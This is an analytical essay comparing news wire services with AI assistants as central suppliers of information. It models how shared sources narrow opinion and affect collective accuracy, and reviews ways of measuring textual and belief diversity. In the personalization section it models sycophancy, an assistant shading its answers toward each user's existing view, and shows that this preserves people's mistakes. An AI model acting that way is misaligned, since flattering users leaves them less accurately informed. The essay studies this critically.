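# Central information suppliers and the narrowing of belief, from wire services to language models

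## How a few suppliers came to serve many outlets and users

A wire service, or news agency, gathers news and sends the same reports to many newspapers, broadcasters and websites. The Associated Press (AP), Reuters and Agence France-Presse are the best known. The name comes from the telegraph wires that carried the first reports, and journalists still call the text wire copy. Subscribing outlets may print wire copy whole, cut it or rewrite it, so people can read a wire service's reports for years under a local paper's name.

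AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built on language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. They answer questions and help people write. A few companies supply them to an enormous number of people, which has revived an old worry about the press. In 1924 the journalist Will Irwin wrote that American papers had become so similar from coast to coast that the next generation would "think and feel alike". The historian Julia Guarneri quotes the line in Smithsonian magazine's *How Syndicated Columns, Comics and Stories Forever Changed the News Media*, which is as much about syndicated features and newspaper chains as about wire copy. Guarneri concludes that the country never became quite that uniform, although Americans did come to laugh at the same jokes and sew the same dresses. It is an open question whether assistants could narrow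 public opinion where newspapers perhaps did not, and the history of the wire services is a good place to start.

### Why news agencies form

News from far away is expensive to gather and cheap to copy. Suppose a correspondent at a distant war costs $10,000 a week, and sending the reports to each newspaper costs $5. A paper that hires the correspondent alone pays $10,005 a week. If 100 papers share the correspondent, each pays $105, and if 1,000 share, each pays $15. With a fixed cost F, a copying cost c and n subscribers, the price that covers costs is F/n + c, which falls as n grows. To cover its costs, a new service with 100 subscribers would therefore have to charge seven times as much as an established one with 1,000 for the same reports.

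This arithmetic favours a single big supplier. Competition between newspapers was one force against this, because no newspaper wants to sell the same news as its local rival. AP's members could keep local competitors out of the service, so the excluded papers needed a second one. The US Supreme Court cut back that power in a 1945 antitrust ruling.

The first agencies developed alongside the telegraph. Before it, foreign news came by mail, in newspapers that an editor had to translate and reset in type. Across the Atlantic this could take two to four months, according to Revolutions in Communication's *Wire services*, a short online history. In 1846 a group of New York newspapers began to pool the work as the Associated Press. They had the advantage of a major port, where ships brought commercial news from Europe.

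Blondheim (1994), in *News over the Wires*, argues that the telegraph strengthened that advantage, even though a paper in Ohio could now have the news almost as soon as a paper in New York. A line carried one message at a time, so whoever controlled the line controlled what news went down it. From 1867 to 1881 AP and Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, worked as allies, and Blondheim describes them as the first two national monopolies in American private business. Their hold was never quite secure. AP had to keep bargaining with Western Union, and its western branch quarrelled with New York, according to Cameron Blevins' summary of Blondheim's book. By the 1870s some critics wanted the government to take AP over and run it like the post office.

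In Europe, a few news agencies also came to serve many outlets, by dividing territory among themselves. Charles-Louis Havas opened a bureau in Paris in the 1830s to translate foreign newspapers. Two of his employees, Bernhard Wolff and Paul Reuter, later founded agencies in Berlin (1849) and London (1851). In 1870 the three firms signed a treaty that gave Wolff northern and eastern Europe, Reuters the British Empire, and Havas the Mediterranean and Latin America. A deal between Reuters and the Associated Press then brought in the United States.

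Nalbach, in *The Grand Telegraphic Alliance*, attributes the agencies' near-monopolies to cheap rates, fast delivery and coverage that rivals could not match. Nalbach thinks contemporaries exaggerated the agencies' power to manipulate opinion on a vast scale, though the agencies did sell their influence to businessmen and statesmen. The agencies were fast because they used state-owned telegraphs, cheap because they relied on part-timers and non-journalists, and comprehensive because they swapped news with other agencies. These arrangements also made it hard to push a consistent line. A supplier can therefore make many newspapers alike without pushing them toward a particular view.

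In the United States, owners of newspaper chains started AP's main rivals. E. W. Scripps founded United Press in 1907, and William Randolph Hearst founded International News Service in 1909. American editors could choose among three large national services until 1958, when the two services merged as United Press International. Media researchers of the 1970s and 1980s often cited news agencies as a prime example of media that make the world's cultures more alike, and more Anglo-American. Rantanen (2006), in *Foreign dependence and domestic monopoly*, objects that the Anglo-American lead was fairly recent and came only after a long struggle between US and European agencies.

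AP still sent out its reports, Guarneri writes, on the understanding that subscribing editors would cut, embellish or otherwise alter them. The feature syndicates, which sold comic strips, columns and fiction, came to leave editors much less room for changes. They shipped the text already cast in metal printing plates, so a Polish or Yiddish daily could not even translate it. By 1931 the country had more than 160 syndicates, up from 40 in 1913, and one writer could fill the sports column of a hundred papers. The form in which a supplier delivers its text therefore matters as well as the number of suppliers, because editors can rewrite a telegram more easily than a printing plate.

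### Assistants as suppliers

The companies that make assistants have much the same cost structure. Developing a model is a very large fixed cost. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $7.7 billion in shared AI research costs for the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). One more answer costs very little by comparison, and less than it used to. Google said in its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that responses in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, were cheaper than at any time since launch. Unlike another copy of a telegraph dispatch, which was nearly free, every answer takes fresh computation, so serving a billion users is a significant expense. But the research cost does not grow with each new user, and a newcomer who wants an equally good model has to spend a large sum before serving anyone.

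The largest suppliers already reach more people than any newspaper. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Alphabet said in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, and Google had reported more than 1 billion monthly users for AI Mode in July. These are the companies' own counts. Adding them up would count many people twice, and a monthly user may have come only once in the month. The counts also miss people who use a model through another company's product. Rijo reports that outside developers' and companies' use of Google's models in their own software, together with Google's other direct model traffic, had reached nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. Someone who reads that output under another company's brand may not notice that it comes from Google's models,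 much as a newspaper reader might never have noticed the AP.

*How people are using GenAI chatbots*, by the OECD.AI team, estimates that an average of 28% of the population across 37 countries visited the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude websites in January 2026, up from about 18% a year before. More than half of people aged 25 to 34 used at least one of the three, compared with about 8% of those 65 and over. The estimate counts people who visited more than one site only once. It leaves out people who use only the apps, so it is probably low. The paper also found that nearly everyone who visits a smaller chatbot visits one of the big three.

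The figures below show how concentrated supply is, measured by share of web visits to seven large assistants. They come from Similarweb data that the marketing agency Momentic published in *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026).

| Assistant | February 2025 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 76.5% | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemini (Google) | 5.6% | 14.0% | 24.7% |
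| Claude (Anthropic) | 1.4% | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Grok, Perplexity and Copilot together | 4.5% | 6.3% | 3.4% |

Three companies had 93% of these visits in October 2026, but the market has become less concentrated. A standard measure of concentration is the number of equal-sized firms that would make a market just as concentrated, calculated as the inverse of the sum of the squared market shares. On these figures, that number rose from about 1.7 in February 2025 to about 2.5 in October 2026. More suppliers add variety only if their answers differ, which market shares don't measure.

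The shares are also less certain than the decimals suggest. They cover websites but not phone apps, and they leave out Meta AI, which runs inside Meta's own apps, and the big Chinese assistants such as Doubao and Qwen. For the United States, Rijo reports that the research firm Comscore, which counted prompts instead of visits, put ChatGPT at 50% and Gemini at 30% in June 2026. Momentic's count of US web visits for October has them at 62.9% and 16.5%. The two measures are four months apart and use different units, and Comscore did not publish a margin of error. Both put ChatGPT ahead of Gemini and show a few firms handling most of the traffic.

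People who use an assistant do not necessarily get news from it. The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, based its *Digital News Report 2026* on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents said they used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. The rate was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news. Growth came mostly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, while Press Gazette, a journalism trade publication, reported no rise in the UK and US.

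Assistants are far less central to news than the wires were, but the 10% figure probably understates their influence on opinion. The chapter deals with standalone chatbots, and someone who reads an AI summary above search results may not think of it as using one. People also form views on vaccines, rent control or a foreign war by asking assistants questions they wouldn't describe as getting the news.

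In the same survey, the most common use of chatbots for news was asking a follow-up question (42% of users), ahead of getting the latest news (35%), and a third of users asked the chatbot to judge how reliable a source was. Among all respondents, 4% said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original story, compared with 19% for search engines. But only 9% of people in those markets used chatbots for news at all, so the rate among users was around four in ten, if they remember their habits correctly.

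### From supplier to belief

Influence from a central supplier passes through three stages: what the supplier sends, what outlets print or assistants answer, and what people believe. For a wire service, the first stage is the day's copy and the second is the newspaper page. For an assistant, the first is the model and any documents it fetches from the web, and the second is the answer a user sees. A loss of variety at one stage need not carry over to the next. Three hundred papers may receive the same dispatch, a third of them may print it, and their readers may skip it or disbelieve it. Most studies observe one stage and infer the others, and much of the disagreement about both wires and assistants comes from treating findings about text as findings about what people believe.

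Homogenization means a fall in variety, so anyone using the word needs to say what has become less varied. If twenty newspapers print the same paragraph about a flood on the Mississippi, their wording has become alike. If each paper sends its own reporter and writes its own story, but all twenty put the flood on the front page and none mentions a strike in Ohio, their topics have become alike. Norms are the rules that people in a trade take for granted about how to do the job. They become alike when reporters at all twenty papers come to feel that a proper story quotes both the governor and the governor's critics and leaves out the reporter's own view. Readers' beliefs have become more alike if their answers to whether Washington should pay for new levees are closer together than before.

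That last definition concerns the spread of opinion, meaning how far apart people's answers are, which is easy to confuse with the average. If every reader's support for levees rises by the same small amount, the average changes but the spread does not. A shared source can also cause a common error, a mistake that many people hold because they took it from the same place, such as a wrong death toll. These people hold the same belief about a single fact, but they may still disagree bitterly about whom to blame for the flood.

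The analogy between wires and assistants is weakest at the second stage. Newspaper editors chose a few dispatches out of many, cut them, wrote the headlines and set them beside local stories, and editors in different towns chose differently. An assistant's answers usually reach the user without an editor, which removes one source of variety. Other differences add variety. A wire service sent every subscriber essentially the same text, while an assistant composes each answer afresh and can fit it to the user. Users also choose much of the topic by asking questions, so two neighbours with the same assistant may never ask it about the same thing, whereas neighbours who read the same paper in 1930 saw the same front page. Users can also ask an assistant what it has left out, which readers could not ask the AP, and the survey figures on follow-up questions suggest that many do something similar.

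## What a shared source does to the beliefs of a population: the models

Editors who cut wire copy and users who question an assistant's answer both combine a shared source with their own judgement. How much this matters depends on how heavily people rely on the source and how often it is wrong. A small model makes this relationship precise and shows that a shared source can leave the typical person better informed while making the public's collective judgement worse.

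### One shared answer

Suppose 10,000 people each estimate the cost of new levees, which is really $100 million. Their errors are independent, with standard deviation s. Everyone then asks the same assistant, whose answer has an error with standard deviation t. Each person's final estimate is a weighted average, with weight w on the assistant's answer and 1 − w on their own original estimate.

Everyone gets the same answer, so it adds nothing to the differences between people. Their private estimates still differ, but each person multiplies theirs by 1 − w, so the spread of opinion is (1 − w)s.

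A person's final error is w times the assistant's error plus (1 − w) times their own private error. These two errors are independent, so their variances add, and an individual's expected squared error is w²t² + (1 − w)²s². Averaging over n people divides the variance of the private errors by n but leaves the assistant's error unchanged, because everyone shares it. The expected squared error of the crowd's average is therefore w²t² + (1 − w)²s²/n.

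The table uses s = $10 million and t = $4 million, so the assistant is a good deal more accurate than the typical person. "Typical error" means the square root of the expected squared error.

| | No assistant (w = 0) | Half weight (w = 0.5) | Best weight for an individual (w = 0.86) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread between people | 10 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Typical error of an individual | 10 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
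| Typical error of the crowd's average | 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

When people give the assistant's answer half weight, the typical individual error nearly halves, but the error of the average grows twentyfold because everyone now shares the assistant's mistake and averaging can't remove it. The last column uses the weight that minimizes an individual's own squared error, s²/(s² + t²). This weight is more than half, so people who are neither lazy nor gullible and only want to be right should rely on the assistant even more, which makes the average worse still.

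For any set of estimates, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of the estimates. This is because each person's error is the crowd's error plus that person's distance from the crowd's average. When the errors are squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish, because distances from an average sum to zero. We can use this identity to check the numbers above. Without the assistant, the crowd's squared error is 100 − 99.99 = 0.01. With the assistant, it is 29 − 24.9975 = 4.0025, whose square root is about 2. The crowd's squared error rose by about 4 because the assistant cut individual squared error by 71 but cut the variance by about 75.

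Now suppose the assistant puts the cost at $104 million, and the private errors follow a bell curve. If people give that answer half the weight in their estimates, the estimates centre on $102 million instead of the true $100 million. Most people's estimates are now closer to the truth, and the share within $5 million of it rises from 38% to 64%. But if the town votes on whether the levees will cost more than $101 million, the share wrongly voting yes rises from 46% to 58%, so the majority is now wrong.

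Three things limit the harm. The crowd's average matters only where something depends on it, such as an election or a market. Even the worsened average is closer to the truth than most individuals are. And in a group of 18 people or fewer, giving the assistant half the weight improves the average as well, because the private errors of so few people cancel poorly.

The most important assumption, that people's errors were independent before they asked the assistant, is rarely true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, language and methods among the common causes that push people's judgements in the same direction. Suppose the private estimates already share an error with a standard deviation of 5, perhaps because everyone read the same newspaper, and this error is unrelated to the assistant's. The crowd's average is then off by about 5 before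 anyone asks the assistant, and by only about 3.2 after everyone gives its answer half weight. At that weight, the assistant improves the average whenever the existing shared error has a standard deviation above about 2.3. Whether a shared assistant damages collective judgement therefore depends on how independent its users were to begin with.

### Several suppliers

Competition between suppliers does little to reduce the error people share if the suppliers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose k assistants serve equal groups of people, each assistant's error has standard deviation t, and the correlation between any two assistants' errors is r. In a large crowd, the common part of the error is then wt√((1 + (k − 1)r)/k). If this is 2 with one assistant, it falls to about 0.9 with five assistants whose errors are independent. If r is 0.8, five assistants reduce it only to about 1.83, and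 no number of assistants could bring it below about 1.79.

When market shares are unequal, the effective number of suppliers, about 2.5 by web visits in October 2026, replaces k. With r at 0.8, the common error would be about 1.88, barely better than with a monopoly. With independent errors, it would be about 1.26. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but the formula shows why the similarity of assistants' answers matters at least as much as the number of assistants. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) takes the same view in its title, using "knowledge collapse" to mean a continuous narrowing of ideas.

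### Influence in networks and elections

*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) models people who also talk to each other. Everyone starts with an independent, unbiased estimate and then repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the opinions around them. In a connected network, opinions settle on a single value, a weighted average of the starting estimates in which each person's weight is their influence. Golub and Jackson prove that a growing society converges on the truth if and only if the largest influence shrinks towards zero. This fails if a small group keeps a fixed share of everyone's attention, however large the society becomes.

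For example, suppose each reader gives equal weight to their own opinion and an editor's, while the editor weights their own opinion and every reader's equally. The editor ends up with about a third of the total influence, whether there are a thousand readers or a million, so about a third of the editor's initial error remains in what everyone comes to believe. If the editor ignores the readers, all of it remains. Everyone agrees in the end whether or not the society is wise, so agreement alone is not evidence that people have found the truth.

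A shared source can do more harm to a majority vote than to an average. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If voters judge independently and each is right with the same probability p above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. An opinion leader changes this result if each voter copies the leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently. When the leader is wrong, only voters who didn't copy can be right, and in a large electorate those who are right make up a share of about (1 − copying probability) × p. They form a majority only if the copying probability is below 1 − 1/(2p).

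For voters who are right 55% of the time, that limit is only about 9%. Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, use this case to show how a better leader can produce worse decisions. If a leader is right 60% of the time and 5% of voters follow, a large electorate will outvote the leader's mistakes. If a leader is right 80% of the time and 20% follow, the followers decide the majority, so even a huge electorate is right only about 80% of the time. Cato and Inoue assume that people follow more accurate leaders more often, which is sensible for each voter. In small electorates, the more accurate leader can still lead to better decisions.

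In *To Lead or to be Led*, Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024) extend the theorem to many options and to voters of unequal ability, some of them unreliable. They find the same 9% limit when the average voter is ten percentage points more likely to support the right option than any rival. They also note that several perfectly correlated leaders are equivalent to one, just as five assistants with the same errors are.

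These results depend on followers taking the same signal on the same question. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that a shared influence does not easily establish independence or rule it out. Two jurors might learn from the same handbook how to weigh testimony and still make their mistakes on different cases. An assistant that teaches people how to check a claim could in principle work like the handbook, whereas one that gives them verdicts is closer to the opinion leader.

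### Choosing from the same list

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there are cases in which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

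For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, of whom one is good and two are useless. A human recruiter ranks the good one first 50% of the time, and second or third 25% of the time each. The algorithm ranks the good one first 60% of the time, and second or third 20% of the time each. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list, so one of them gets the good applicant 80% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the second recruiter independently ranks the applicants left after the first has chosen, and one of the firms gets the good applicant about 81% of the time. Yet either firm would gain by switching to the algorithm while the other kept its recruiter.

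One of the two conditions is that, when two equally accurate lists disagree about the top name, each list's top name is better on average than its second name. Consulting a second list is then more useful than going further down the first. The other condition is that a firm choosing second does better when the firm before it chose less accurately.

The loss in the example is small, and later work suggests this may be common. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The hiring model also fits belief poorly, because two people can both believe the right cost of a levee, while two firms can't both hire the same person. It fits the choice of topics better. If two newspapers pick their investigations from the same wire service's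 list, a story missing from that list may go uncovered.

### When the source depends on its users

The models described so far treat the assistant's accuracy as fixed. But assistants learn from what people write, and people increasingly write after consulting assistants. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds this loop to the network model. In each period, people mix their neighbours' opinions with the assistant's output, which moves towards a weighted average of people's current beliefs. Everyone reaches the same belief with or without the assistant, so the model concerns the error people share and has little to do with lasting disagreement.

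Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues divide the population into a majority and a minority who listen mostly to their own group. Majority opinions then already count for more than the group's size warrants, and an assistant that quickly absorbs current opinion passes that imbalance back to the population. Because nobody knows exactly how segregated a society is or who relies on the assistant, they look for training weights that would improve the consensus across a range of conditions. Many weights work if the assistant updates slowly enough, but almost none do once its speed passes a certain threshold. When the majority is twice the size of the minority and both groups rely on the assistant equally, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes the consensus worse.

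The paper also considers specialized sources, including local newspapers. Each learns only from the group with first-hand knowledge of its topic, and that group relies on it most. Under these assumptions, specialized sources improve the consensus on every topic, and replacing them with one global source worsens the consensus on at least one topic. A local newspaper that mostly reprints stories from elsewhere would not satisfy the first assumption.

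A shared source could also reduce how much people find out. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) credits Peterson (2024) with the argument that reliance on AI narrows public knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use "knowledge collapse" to mean that the stock of general knowledge falls to zero, rather than that it narrows.

To treat a difficult patient well, a doctor needs general knowledge of the disease and specific knowledge of the case, and working out the case adds to both. The specific knowledge helps the doctor, while the general lesson mostly helps other doctors. If an AI agent gives good advice about the patient, the doctor doesn't have to work out the case, and no one writes down the general lesson.

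Let X be the precision of general knowledge (one over the variance of its error) and E the community's total learning effort. Next period's precision X′ satisfies 1/X′ = 1/(X + aE) + d, where a is the public knowledge gained per unit of effort and d is how fast the world changes. Less effort now therefore leaves less general knowledge in the next period, which lowers the reward for effort because, in this model, specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

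The outcome depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. If a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by more than 4%, a community that starts with too little knowledge eventually loses all of it, and once the AI's advice is accurate enough, every community does. If effort responds less strongly, this collapse does not occur, but more accurate advice still lowers the long-run stock of knowledge. The 4% threshold comes from the model's particular equations, so it is not a forecast for any real profession. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse is conditional, and unlikely where professional norms, curiosity or institutional duties keep people learning.

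The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar find that if AI makes discoveries of its own, the stock of general knowledge settles above zero even without human effort. They cite falling activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow as a sign that people already contribute less where an assistant can answer. This supports the first step of their argument, but not the conclusion that general knowledge falls to zero.

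Wire services are only a partial precedent, because they employed reporters and so added to the information they distributed. A newspaper that withdrew its statehouse reporter because AP's copy was good enough would be closer to the doctor. How readers respond to a bad answer also matters. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* describes simulations by Collins and colleagues (2026) of Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying fails to make a population more successful on average. The paradox persisted when people had access to an AI system, but disappeared when they could learn for themselves after a failed copy.

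### Shared and personalized assistants

An assistant can also give different people different answers. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models this for writing style, not belief. Each writer has a preferred style and moves a fraction λ of the way towards the assistant's. With one shared assistant, the difference between any two writers is multiplied by 1 − λ, just as the spread of opinion is multiplied by 1 − w in the levee example. Retraining the assistant on what the writers produce moves the common style but leaves the writers just as far apart.

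Personalization preserves more of the differences between authors. Let ρ be the share of each assistant's new training that comes from its own user's writing, with the rest coming from everyone's. The factor becomes (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ). With λ at one half, authors keep half their differences if ρ is 0, three quarters if ρ is two thirds, and all of them if ρ is 1. This result assumes that personalization makes the assistant more like its user.

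When applied to beliefs, that kind of personalization makes individuals less accurate. Suppose the levee assistant gives each user an answer that is one third its own estimate and two thirds the user's. This is a crude form of sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with the view its user has expressed. If users give this answer half weight, the spread between people is 8.3 instead of 5, and the error of the average is only about 0.7. But the typical individual error is 8.4 instead of 5.4, because the assistant preserves diversity mainly by preserving people's mistakes. Tailoring the explanation to the user, but not the facts, would not have this effect.

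Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how far to conform. Writers conform too much when others value distinctive writing, because each ignores the value of their own distinctiveness to everyone else. The researchers note that the worst-case loss from shared advice in matching markets is a factor of two, but the loss of stylistic diversity in their model has no such limit across all cases. If nobody values distinctiveness, conformity is useful standardization and causes no loss.

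### The case for convergence

In the levee example, most of the disagreement that the assistant removes is error. If it always gave the right figure, people would move closer to each other and to the truth, and the crowd's average would improve. Less disagreement about whether a vaccine works or where a flood will crest is good if people are converging on the right answer. Diversity is useful in the crowd-error identity because people are wrong in different directions, but it would be better if they were right.

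A shared source can also pool what people already know. If the assistant reported the average of the 10,000 private estimates, people who gave its answer half weight would cut their typical individual error to about 5, and the error of their average would stay at 0.1. An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2011) is broadly consistent with this. Knowledge Problem's *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* reports that people who saw others' estimates moved closer together, but their average did not become more accurate. One would expect this, since the group as a whole had learned nothing new. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, better pooling of human knowledge always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, even though very accurate personal advice can do the opposite.

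Sharing sources also changes the information available to each person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation makes people less different from each other but gives each of them a wider range of sources. A reader in a one-newspaper town who starts asking an AI assistant questions may become more like readers elsewhere but also see more arguments than before.

Coordination has a value of its own. During a flood, it may matter more that everyone uses the same evacuation route than that the route is the best one. A council can't settle a levee budget while its members work from different cost figures, and one agreed figure that is slightly wrong may be more useful to them than ten independent ones. But when a shared figure is wrong, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake, which is most serious when the mistake is large and hard to reverse.

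The accuracy formulas do not apply when a question has no correct answer. Whether Washington should pay for the levees depends partly on what people owe each other, so an average opinion on it has no error to measure. The formula for the spread still holds, and people who give half weight to the same opinion end up half as far apart. Whether this narrowing is a loss depends on whether they found the argument persuasive or stopped looking for other arguments.

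## How sameness is measured in text and in opinion

To find out whether a shared source has narrowed what people write or believe, researchers need to quantify how similar the texts or opinions are. Every measure leaves something out, and two careful studies of the same newspapers can have different results just because their measures differ.

### Wording

The usual way to find copied text is to count shared runs of words. A program lists every sequence of three consecutive words, called a 3-gram, in each article. It then divides the number of 3-grams that two articles share by the number that appear in either. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no 3-gram in common.

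Small changes in wording have a large effect on the share of 3-grams (three-word sequences) that two texts have in common. "The river rose six feet overnight" contains four 3-grams. If a second newspaper prints "ten" instead of "six", three of the four change, and the two sentences share only one of seven distinct 3-grams, or 14%. A scanner that misreads "six" as "slx" has the same effect.

Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, measured how much text newspapers' copies of the same wire article share. Annotators read front pages from American newspapers on four days between 1930 and 1974 and grouped articles that came from the same original, even when editors had cut them heavily. On average, two copies of the same article shared only 30% of their 3-grams, and 19% of pairs had no run of ten words in common.

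The alternative is an embedding model, a language model that turns each text into hundreds of numbers, which act as its coordinates. Silcock and colleagues trained one on labelled pairs of articles to place copies of the same dispatch close together and separate reports of the same event further apart. They then linked every pair of articles closer than a set distance and treated each cluster of linked articles as one dispatch.

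They scored each method with the adjusted Rand index, which compares the method's groups with the annotators'. The plain Rand index is the share of article pairs on which the method and the annotators agree, either by grouping the articles together or by keeping them apart. But almost all pairs in a newspaper archive are unrelated. The test set had about 55,000 pairs of copies and 101 million pairs of different articles, so a method that found no copies at all would agree with the annotators on 99.95% of pairs.

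The adjusted index corrects for this. It equals (R − E)/(1 − E), where R is the plain index and E is the average value R would have if the method kept the sizes of its groups but filled them at random. A perfect method scores 1, and one no better than chance scores about 0. Suppose the annotators find that articles A, B and C came from one dispatch, D and E from another, and F from neither. A method that groups the articles correctly, except that it leaves C on its own, matches their grouping on 13 of the 15 pairs, so R is 0.87. E is 0.67, which gives an adjusted score of 0.59.

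The embedding method scored 91.5, with scores multiplied by 100. Locality-sensitive hashing, a fast shortcut that gives texts short codes likely to match when the texts share many sequences of words, scored 73.7. Counting every overlap scored only slightly higher, at 75.0.

A gap this large can change a researcher's conclusions about history. In a collection of 10 million articles, the embedding method found about 810,000 reprinted articles, each printed 6.4 times on average. Hashing found about 486,000, each printed 11.6 times on average. The average in the hand-labelled sample was 6.3, so hashing had probably merged unrelated articles. A researcher who relied on it would have concluded that fewer dispatches were reprinted, and that each reached far more papers.

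The embedding method makes some mistakes too. It sometimes joins two articles that share a quotation, or an early report and its update, and it misses copies that an editor cut heavily. The counts also depend on which articles are kept. *Newswire* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 138 million front-page articles and kept only those that appeared more than three times, because smaller groups were mostly duplicate scans of one newspaper. Its archive therefore leaves out dispatches that only two papers printed. It also leaves out anything that no editor put on a front page, so it records only part of what the wires sent.

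Assistants seldom repeat each other word for word, so researchers use an embedding model to measure how close their answers are. The common score, cosine similarity, is 1 when the embeddings of two texts point in the same direction. The score means little without a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to unrelated prompts typically score about 0.11, while answers to the same prompt that express different ideas score about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs expressing different ideas scored above 0.8, a threshold earlier researchers had used as a sign of convergence.

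A fair baseline would also include human answers. Models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compare it to a river, but human writers have made the same comparison since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but did not use the responses because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

### Topics

Newspapers can cover the same subjects in different words. To compare what a wire service offered with what a paper printed, researchers often sort the stories into categories, rank the categories by volume for the service and for the paper, and correlate the two rankings. With n categories and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a category's two ranks. If there are five categories and the rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring ones, the correlation is 0.9.

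Chance would produce a correlation at least this high about 4% of the time, because 5 of the 120 possible orderings of five categories do at least as well. Rank correlation also ignores amounts. Suppose a wire divides its copy among politics, war, crime, business and sport in the proportions 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10, and a paper prints them in the proportions 80, 8, 6, 4 and 2. The correlation is 1, although the paper is mostly about politics and the wire is not. A paper might also match the wire's proportions exactly while choosing different stories within each category.

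A correlation between a wire service's news priorities and a newspaper's is hard to interpret, because a war will push foreign news up both lists whether or not the editor takes any guidance from the wire. To study influence, researchers also need some way to separate the wire's choices from the events themselves.

Norms have no standard measure, so a researcher has to pick a visible sign of a norm, such as the share of stories that quote both sides of a dispute, and hope that it reflects what reporters believe they ought to do.

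### Claims

Two answers can also give the same information in different words. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared the claims in answers directly. They put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models, then used another language model to break the answers into individual claims. A program grouped claims that implied each other, so "the levee failed on Tuesday" and "on Tuesday the levee gave way" would count as one.

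They then calculated the effective number of claims, which is the number of equally common claims that would be as diverse as the uneven set they observed. They used exp(−Σ p ln p), the exponential of the entropy, where p is each claim's share of the total. Another common version is 1/Σp², the inverse of the sum of squared shares, which gives about 2.5 effective suppliers when applied to the market shares of assistants. Ecologists use both to measure species diversity.

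| Shares of the claims | Plain count | Entropy version | Inverse sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten at 10% each | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One at 55%, nine at 5% each | 10 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| One at 55%, five at 9% each | 6 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Four at 25% each | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The choice of index can reverse a conclusion. A source with one dominant claim and nine rare ones is more diverse than a source with four equal claims by the entropy version, and less diverse by the inverse sum of squares. The indices also fall by different amounts when claims disappear. If four of the nine rare claims disappear and the other five take over their share, the plain count falls by 40%, the entropy version by 23% and the inverse sum of squares by only 5%.

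The inverse sum of squares is based on the chance that two randomly chosen claims are the same, so it suits the question of whether two neighbours will hear the same thing. It is close to useless for detecting the loss of minority views, for which the entropy version or the plain count is better. I would want any study of narrowing to report at least two of these measures, along with the share of the most common claim. The share matters because an effective number near 2 can mean either two equally common claims or one dominant claim and several rare ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found an effective number of 1.86 among answers that gave a single metaphor for time, and 85% of those answers used the river.

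Sample size matters too, because a more diverse source needs a larger sample before its rare claims appear. If 200 of 1,000 collected claims appear only once, the next claim has roughly a 20% chance of being new, so the sample covers about 80% of what the source produces. Wright and colleagues estimated this coverage for each model and discarded claims from the better-covered samples until coverage was equal. Without that step, a comparison would understate the diversity of the most diverse models.

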